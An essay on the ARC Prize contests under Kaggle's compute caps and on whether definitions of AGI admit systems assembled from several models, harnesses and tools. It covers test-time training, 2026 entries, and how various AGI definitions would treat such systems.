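Without internet access, an entry cannot call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude, so competitors have to use an open model whose weights they can load onto Kaggle's machine. For ARC-AGI-2, that machine has four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each, and a run can last up to twelve hours. Each run covers all 240 hidden puzzles. Scores on the 120 semi-private puzzles appear on the public leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the 120 private ones decide the prizes. ARC Prize puts the computing budget at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, whereas a verified run outside the contest may cost $10,000.

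Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, calculated how many tokens the limit allows. On the four processors, a model with 27 billion parameters writes about 490 tokens a second, or 21 million in twelve hours. The puzzles contain about 340 test grids, which leaves about 62,000 tokens per grid. In December 2024, o3-preview used roughly that many in one attempt, and it made at least six attempts per puzzle.

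The 2026 ARC Prize rules require competitors to release their own code under a licence with almost no conditions before they receive their private scores, so nobody can decide to keep a method secret after learning that it has won.

### Training on the puzzle itself

The winners in 2024 and 2025 both relied on test-time training, which changes the model's weights during the test. The commercial models on ARC Prize's leaderboard keep the same weights throughout, but an entry that carries its own model can retrain it for every puzzle. Nguyen and Trinh describe how the ARChitects, the 2024 winners, did this, along with later teams' variations. Put together, the method works as follows:

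1. Before the contest, the team trains a language model on many ARC-style puzzles until it can write an output grid as text.
2. During the run, the system turns a hidden puzzle's example pairs into practice questions. If the pairs are A, B and C, it can hide the output of C and have the model work it out from A and B, then hide A or B instead. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each question, so three pairs yield 24.
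3. It briefly trains the model on these questions. NVARC, the 2025 winner, trained only a small set of added weights, separately for each puzzle.
4. The retrained model writes candidate answers to the real question piece by piece. A grid's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so it can only fall as the grid grows. If the cut-off is 10% and a half-written grid has already dropped to 9%, the system abandons every grid that begins that way.
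5. The system rotates and reflects the puzzle again and checks how probable the model finds each candidate in each view. It submits the two that do best overall.

The last step is a rough verifier, because a rule such as "extend the line to the wall" holds in every orientation of the grid, while a lucky guess may look plausible in only one. The training uses only what a human test-taker would see. It also avoids Greenblatt's dispute with Chollet over whether language models learn during a test, because here the weights change.

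NVARC consisted of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, who applied the method to a model with four billion parameters. They had first trained the model on 3.26 million samples, many of them from synthetic puzzles. Their run cost about 20 cents a puzzle.

### Scores with and without the cap

| Contest | Winner's private score | Best uncapped score near the deadline |
|---|---|---|
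| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | 53.6%, Berman's evolving programs |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | 29.4%, Berman's loop with Grok 4 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 (Standard); 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra (Provider Adapter) |

The uncapped scores come from the semi-private sets, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, the gaps are small for such different budgets. In 2025, Berman spent about 150 times as much per puzzle as NVARC and scored five points higher. NVARC's small model also beat Grok 4 used on its own, which scored about 16%.

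In the May 2025 paper that introduced ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues reported that the 2024 winner, the ARChitects' system, scored 56.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while the released version of o3, a commercial model, scored 53.0%. On ARC-AGI-2, the ARChitects' system scored 2.5% and o3 scored 3.0%. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

In the first two years, the timing of the deadlines made the capped entries look more competitive than they would have soon afterward. o3-preview passed 75% two weeks after Berman's 53.6%, even with its smaller compute budget, and Poetiq's loop reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 a month after the 2025 deadline.

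ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Chen received the first grand prize in the contest's history, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). ARC Prize had promised to pay it to the top team even if that team scored below 85%, because this was ARC-AGI-2's last year as a contest. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, where the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

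Faisal also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness. Tufa Labs therefore slightly outscored OpenAI's newest model while using a single graphics processor. The comparison favours Tufa Labs, though, because contestants may build any harness they like, while the Standard harness leaves the model with only its own notes.

### Inside a 2026 entry

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Both scores come from the public leaderboards, not the private evaluations that decided the prizes. The ARC-AGI-2 entry ran on four L4 processors for twelve hours. The ARC-AGI-3 contest uses a different machine, and that entry had one RTX PRO 6000 for nine hours.

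Both entries run an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside Codex. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents work on a puzzle in separate workspaces, each writing and testing programs. A refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. On ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries a few moves at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the scripts worth reusing. The files remain available when the context window fills up. The agent learns only through its context and these files, with no training on the test games. Developers had already built most of these techniques around commercial models.

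The hard part was fitting the system on the machine. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has more than 100 billion parameters, divided among many sub-networks called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. Frieder removed some of the experts, stored the remaining weights at three bits each and trained the model further to limit the damage from this compression. To speed up generation, a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. Frieder also trained the model with reinforcement learning on recordings of the system's own runs. One submission in each contest used the resulting weights, and the ARC-AGI-3 submission switched to them six hours into the run. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary choices rather than to any one component.

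Other competitors started from the same open model and did much worse. Like Frieder, Nguyen and Trinh compressed the model and gave it a tool for checking programs, so the two designs were broadly similar. Their best result with it on ARC-AGI-2 was 56.67%, about 30 points below Frieder's score on the same puzzles and processors.

Scores varied even more on ARC-AGI-3. At the contest's first checkpoint in June, ARC Prize gave first place to The Duck, an early Tufa Labs entry in which a smaller Qwen model played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools had made the model play worse. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) later compared The Duck's harness with a new one, Sarbloh, which converts the raw grid into objects and spatial relations. Both harnesses ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the same processor. Sarbloh scored 16.53%, 13.7 times The Duck's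 score, which implies that The Duck scored about 1.2%. Frieder's score of 75.56% came from a compressed version of the same model running on the same type of processor.

When hardware is capped, the harness can still account for most of the difference between two entries. A capped score is therefore no better than an uncapped one for judging how much of the result is due to the model.

### Effort before the run

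Pfister and Jud noted that the rules do not limit the computing used for training. Competitors start from open models that large companies have trained at their own expense, and the $50 covers neither that training nor a team's own preparation. Nguyen and Trinh spent 56 hours of computing, followed by a 26-hour audit, on a collection of 12,000 puzzle rules and about 96,000 synthetic puzzles. None of the models they trained on synthetic puzzles beat the version of NVARC's model they trained only on real puzzles.

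Trial runs also use computing time that the final score doesn't reflect. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles, which would have taken over three months of machine time if each had used its full twelve hours. Repeated runs can inflate a leaderboard position, because a competitor can keep the luckiest one. One of their configurations averaged 33.06% over five runs, and its best run scored 34.86%. The separate private set limits this problem, since competitors receive those scores only after they have released their code.

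These contests also don't limit human effort. A second Kaggle contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad prize, is for open models that solve difficult mathematics problems. In the round that NVIDIA's team won, each model had five hours to work on 50 problems. The team submitted a model each evening and waited for the results. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* describes how American team members then passed the results to colleagues in Armenia, Finland, Germany and Northern Ireland, who spent their day testing and modifying new versions, so the work continued around the clock.

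By 1 December 2025, entries in a later round had solved up to 38 of 50 problems, according to the forum discussion *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025). The original poster estimated that the size limit allowed models of about 120 billion parameters, and suspected that most entries also used tools. A score of 47 would win almost $1.6 million, but the last few problems may be much harder than the rest.

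### Is a cap worth having?

ARC Prize's main argument for a cap is that intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". A cap stops a team from raising its score by using much more compute, as OpenAI did with o3-preview, which took 1,024 samples per puzzle, more than Kaggle's machine could have handled. It also encourages small systems. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026, higher than NVARC's winning score from the year before, with about one fiftieth of the parameters.

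A compute cap measures efficiency only crudely, because an entry gets no credit for compute it leaves unused. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program-search system with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each. It can get through all 240 hidden puzzles on Kaggle's machine in under five minutes. The contest would rank it below any system that used the full twelve hours to solve one more puzzle. Case and Danger used the spare time to run NVARC's model as well, and the combination scored 31.53%.

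Reproducibility is a stronger argument for these contests. Anyone with the right processors can download a winning entry and run it again, though identical runs will differ by a point or two. OpenAI never released o3-preview, so nobody outside the company can rerun it. Cutting off the internet also prevents entries from finding leaked answers through web searches or using a provider's hidden tools.

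Critics can reasonably call the limits of four L4 processors and twelve hours arbitrary, since no theory of intelligence implies them. A competitor whose model is slightly too big for the memory has to shrink it or leave it out, so part of the score reflects skill at packing and scheduling. ARC Prize measured Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with no time limit. Under the contest limits, Nguyen and Trinh's entry with this model first scored 26.81%, then reached 44.03% after they trained it on its own successful reasoning and reorganised the run. Most of the gain came from the reorganisation, so much of the initial shortfall was due to scheduling rather than reasoning ability. They had the program stop long chains of thought at a fixed length, give every grid one long attempt before starting any second attempts, and write code to check each answer.

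The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% on the same machine, so the gain must have come from better open models and better ways of running them, not cheaper hardware. With a limit in dollars, falling hardware prices may let a system that exceeds the limit this year meet it in a few years without any improvement.

Capped entries also caught up with uncapped systems quickly. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, and OpenAI reported 85.0% for GPT-5.5 in April. Capped entries had passed 85% by the time the contest closed on 2 November, within about nine months of Gemini's result and seven months of GPT-5.5's. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs scored 72.56% no more than two months after GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness.

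Few people expected this result. In January 2026, the ARC Prize report by Chollet and colleagues argued that engineering was the main obstacle to an accurate solution, but that an efficient one still depended on "fundamental science and new ideas". Frieder describes many small improvements, which suggests that most of the progress came from engineering and stronger open models, although other top entries may contain newer ideas. The remaining cost gap was also smaller than it looked, since GPT-5.5 cost $1.87 a puzzle in April, about four and a half times the contest's 42 cents.

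Failure under the hardware limit was therefore weak evidence of any lasting limit on AI. Success is better evidence, because it shows that an ability now takes little compute to run and that outsiders can reproduce it. It doesn't show that training took little compute, since the hardware limit doesn't cover training.

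## Whether definitions of AGI admit assembled systems

Frieder's contest entry combined a compressed open model, OpenAI's coding software, several agents per puzzle and a refiner that revised their answers. Whether a system assembled this way could count as AGI depends on the definition. Bergmann and Downie (2024) report in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* that academics have not agreed on one. Some definitions set conditions on how a system works or where its skill comes from. Others require only a level of performance, so developers can combine any components that reach it.

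### Unity, memory and bought skill

About 1,900 people have contributed forecasts to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, where the estimate in December 2026 was 15 April 2030. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, preserves an earlier version of the criteria. The forecast concerns "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

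- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it
- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions
- average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems

"Unified" means the system must "not simply be cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks". It should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe its progress on the car. A program that sent exam questions to one network, conversation to a second and work on the car to a third would fail, even if each network did its job perfectly. But the clause does not clearly exclude a program that calls GPT, Claude and Gemini, since each of those models can attempt most of the tests.

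The criteria contain little about repeated sampling. On the programming problems, the system's first answer has to be right, so a grader cannot pick the best of several. A harness that chose among its own samples and submitted one would still seem to comply. The exam had no such rule, and Gemini Ultra's 90.0%, from a vote among 32 samples, would have met the required average. Metaculus has since changed the exam criterion.

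*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in them. The paper divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of an "AGI score". It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, and gives both zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what a model learns from experience.

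Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Developers put whole codebases into a model's context window because the model cannot retain them. This takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that build up weeks of material. Developers also add web search because models recall facts unreliably, but search does not give the model a lasting memory of its own experiences.

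The objection is to added parts that make a missing ability harder to notice, as a search tool does. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might itself be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. The objection does not apply to such a module, because it would give the system an ability it lacked.

Chollet set a different condition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper behind ARC Prize's definition of AGI. He treats intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. A high score on a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or training data. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution into a program, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Similarly, a lookup table with unlimited recordings of a video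 game could master that game by finding the closest recorded situation, but it would be useless at any other game.

Chollet therefore distinguishes two kinds of generalization. A system shows "system-centric" generalization when it handles situations it has not met before, and "developer-aware" generalization when its developer has not met them either. The second kind counts the developer as part of the system, so knowledge that a person has written into a harness earns no credit. The number of components is irrelevant. Chollet also remarks that markets, companies and science as an institution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people withhold the word from them only because they are not human-like enough.

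### Definitions that set only a level of performance

OpenAI's 2018 Charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It sets no condition on what those systems contain. A harness that needed a person to steer it would not be autonomous enough to qualify, but one that ran unattended could include any number of models and tools. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a still looser standard that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, under which AGI is an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

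Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the "Levels of AGI" in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) explains that the framework rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th.

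According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, not by the process behind it. But they require some abilities that a crudely assembled system might lack, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification. The paper also cites Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse and propose five levels of generality. Their scale would suit assembled systems better, because adding a component often widens a system's range without making it fully general.

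A definition based on performance still needs rules for the test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging AGI claims, finds that the Levels do not fully specify how human percentiles translate into levels and have no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. It also notes that this choice remains linked to the laboratory that wrote the Levels. Whoever chooses the benchmarks will usually also decide which tools, how many samples and how large a budget to allow, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the Mathematical Olympiad show how much these decisions can affect a score.

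In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) recommend that testers "evaluate the system as a whole, including any built-in tools or modules". They argue that companies often do not disclose how their products work, that the parts may not be separable, and that testing the model alone would not represent the product people use. They add that the human brain also consists of connected modules. Their list of abilities includes tool use.

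Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues go furthest in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), arguing that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent might hand out the work, a second search for company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth run code to analyse them. On this view, AGI could be a "state of affairs" in an economy of agents. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a patchwork that included people as AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and used people only for narrow jobs.

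### Three systems under seven definitions

The first two test cases are GPT-6 Astra with a minimal interface, where its best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7%, and GPT-6 Astra with its provider's memory features, where its best score was 99.9%. The third is Zoom's program, which used models from OpenAI and Google to answer Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows only whether each definition admits each kind of system. Games and exam questions are too narrow to establish that any of these systems is capable enough to be AGI.

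| Definition | One model, minimal interface | Same model, provider's memory features | Program calling several companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | Eligible: a single system | Eligible: the features serve every kind of task | Unclear: the models are not specialists, but the program must be able to explain its answers |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Eligible | Eligible, but long conversations are no substitute for long-term memory | Eligible, but web search is no substitute for recall |
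| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Eligible if the tasks are new to the model and its developers | Eligible on the same condition, since the features contain no advice about the tasks | Eligible only if the tasks are also new to the program's authors |
| OpenAI's Charter | Eligible if highly autonomous | Eligible if highly autonomous | Eligible if highly autonomous |
| Levels of AGI | Eligible: only performance and breadth count | Eligible for the same reason | Eligible for the same reason |
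| Burnell and colleagues | Eligible, but a poor guide to the product | Eligible: built-in features belong to the system | Eligible as Zoom's system, with no credit to either model alone |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Eligible as a single AGI | Eligible as a single AGI | Eligible as a patchwork if the group can do what no member can |

None of the seven definitions makes Astra eligible in one harness but not the other, so the disagreement over its two scores is about how to measure an ability, not what AGI means. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, but this is a prediction it makes in addition to its definition.

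The difference between the scores would also have little effect on the total under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. They place ARC-style puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 of the 100 points. Its two most relevant parts, inferring rules from examples and adapting to feedback, are worth five points combined.

It is hard to tell whether Zoom's system is a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise one by its ability to solve, routinely and across many fields, tasks that none of its members can solve alone. A system can outscore each of its members without having that ability. Suppose that one model can answer questions 1 to 4 of a ten-question exam and another can answer questions 4 to 7. A program that always chose the right model would score seven, against four for each model, without answering any question that both models would get wrong. Zoom's models criticised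 one another's reasoning, so together they may have solved some problems that none could solve alone, but the overall scores do not show how much of the gain came from this and how much from good selection.

### People with notebooks and calculators

People rely on notes, calculators and colleagues, so it can seem unfair to deny a machine the equivalent. Burnell and colleagues concede that testing whole systems makes a model's measured intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They recommend giving the human comparison group the same tools as the AI. The definition from Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters, requires the machine to pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts on various topics.

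In ARC Prize's comparison, Astra could keep notes but the human testers could not. That people use notes too is a reason to test them with notebooks, but it does not by itself justify comparing a machine with notes to people without them. Notes would probably save the testers some moves. They would need to use about half as many moves to match Astra's average with its provider's memory features.

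Tools can change what a test measures even when people and machines have the same ones. If both can search the web during a history test, the result no longer reflects what either remembers. Burnell and colleagues would decide such cases test by test.

Burnell and colleagues want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses, and here they disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues. If a man with amnesia kept his appointments and recognised his friends by writing everything in a diary, Burnell and colleagues would give him credit for it, while Hendrycks and colleagues would say that the diary hides his condition.

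The two positions would differ less if the tests were long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues expect workarounds to fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated context, and a test of that length would reveal the failure without anyone inspecting the system's internals. If a system passed many such tests using only notes and search, it would be hard to say what it still lacked. A condition on the mechanism is most useful when tests are short, because a workaround can pass them and fail later.

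### The engineer's contribution

Lehmann and Vahdati state the main objection to harnesses. If an engineer has to study the failures on each new task, redesign the inputs and add tools, then the engineer, rather than the system, is learning, and transfers that understanding to the system by hand. Tomašev and colleagues also observe that a harness usually contains knowledge of its field and may make the system worse at other work.

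This is a good objection to a harness that someone wrote for a particular test, but a weak one to general features such as compaction, or to a harness that a model writes for itself, as in Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment. Lehmann and Vahdati still treat the complete system as the proper unit of measurement, but they object to how much human redesign each new task requires.

The objection also applies to training. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* uses the term "domain-specific overfitting" both for a harness that contains strategies for the games and for a model trained on synthetic imitations of them. It describes how a company could train a model this way for ARC's earlier puzzles. The company would have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, the model might hardly need to adapt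 during the test. In the same report, from April 2026, ARC Prize argued that leading models fell short of AGI partly because people still had to supply the knowledge and the automatic checks for each field.

A rule against harnesses is a poor substitute for Chollet's condition because developers could still prepare a system for the tasks through training. Tasks the developers could not have anticipated would reveal preparation through either training or a harness.

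### The moving line between model and harness

Chain-of-thought prompting is a precedent for ARC Prize's prediction that general harness ideas will move behind the interfaces of commercial models. In 2022, researchers found that a language model reasoned better if the prompt led it to write out intermediate steps. At first, outsiders used this technique with GPT-3 as part of a harness. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI then developed the idea internally, in projects called Q* and Strawberry, and sold it as part of the o1 model.

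Even a strict definition can be applied to an assembled product. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model responds, so their 57% is the score of a combination of models offered under one name. A provider could also run searches, execute code or hold a vote among samples before returning an answer, and customers would see only the answer.

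A condition on how a system works is difficult to enforce. Under the Metaculus criteria, as Manifold gives them, a "confident credible statement" from the developers is enough to settle the forecast. The developer, which has the most to gain, might then be the only one able to say whether its system was unified.

Packaging alone should not determine whether a system counts as AGI either. Suppose Zoom put its program on a server and sold access to it as a single model. The answers and the cost would stay the same, so a definition that included the new product but excluded the old program would be separating them only by label.

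The distinction between model and harness is still meaningful. With an open model, anyone can remove the surrounding software and test the model alone. Training a model to use a technique, rather than supplying it through the harness, can also make the technique more general. Early chain-of-thought prompts depended on worked examples written by a person, while o1 could reason through questions in many subjects without them. By contrast, a company that hides a puzzle-solving tool behind its interface improves its product only at puzzles. In both cases, the useful evidence is performance on unfamiliar tasks, which can be measured without knowing which parts of the system belong to the model.

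### A definition for each purpose

Chollet's definition is the most suitable for comparing models because it focuses on what each model can learn rather than what its developers prepared. Applying it means using new tasks and a shared interface, and reporting how much experience each model needed. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme is a useful complement. They recommend publishing the scores for all ten abilities, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would still be severely impaired.

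Neither is a good basis for forecasting economic effects. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not predict automation. For that purpose they define "Replacement AI", which performs almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. The definition in OpenAI's Charter is similar but omits cost. An employer can use a collection of specialised programs as readily as a single system, but will not use either if it costs much more than staff.

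The unity clause makes the Metaculus question a poor guide here too. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised agents to spread because a leading general model is too expensive for most jobs. If they are right, assembled systems could take over a good deal of work while the question remained unresolved.

The forecasts also vary greatly with the standard. In October 2025, the estimate was June 2033 for a general system and October 2027 for the less demanding version, which Anthony (2020) had posted on the same site as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

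Anyone judging what a deployed system could do, for example before allowing it into a hospital or bank, needs to examine the whole system, including its tools, its memory and any other agents it can call. Burnell and colleagues consider tests on real workflows essential for this and do not regard their own cognitive tests as a substitute. The assessment also needs to consider the best harness users could build, since the same weights may do far more in it than in the one the company ships.

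A narrow definition of AGI poses a safety risk because a group of ordinary agents could become collectively capable without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and that testing each agent separately would miss it. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that the strongest groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.
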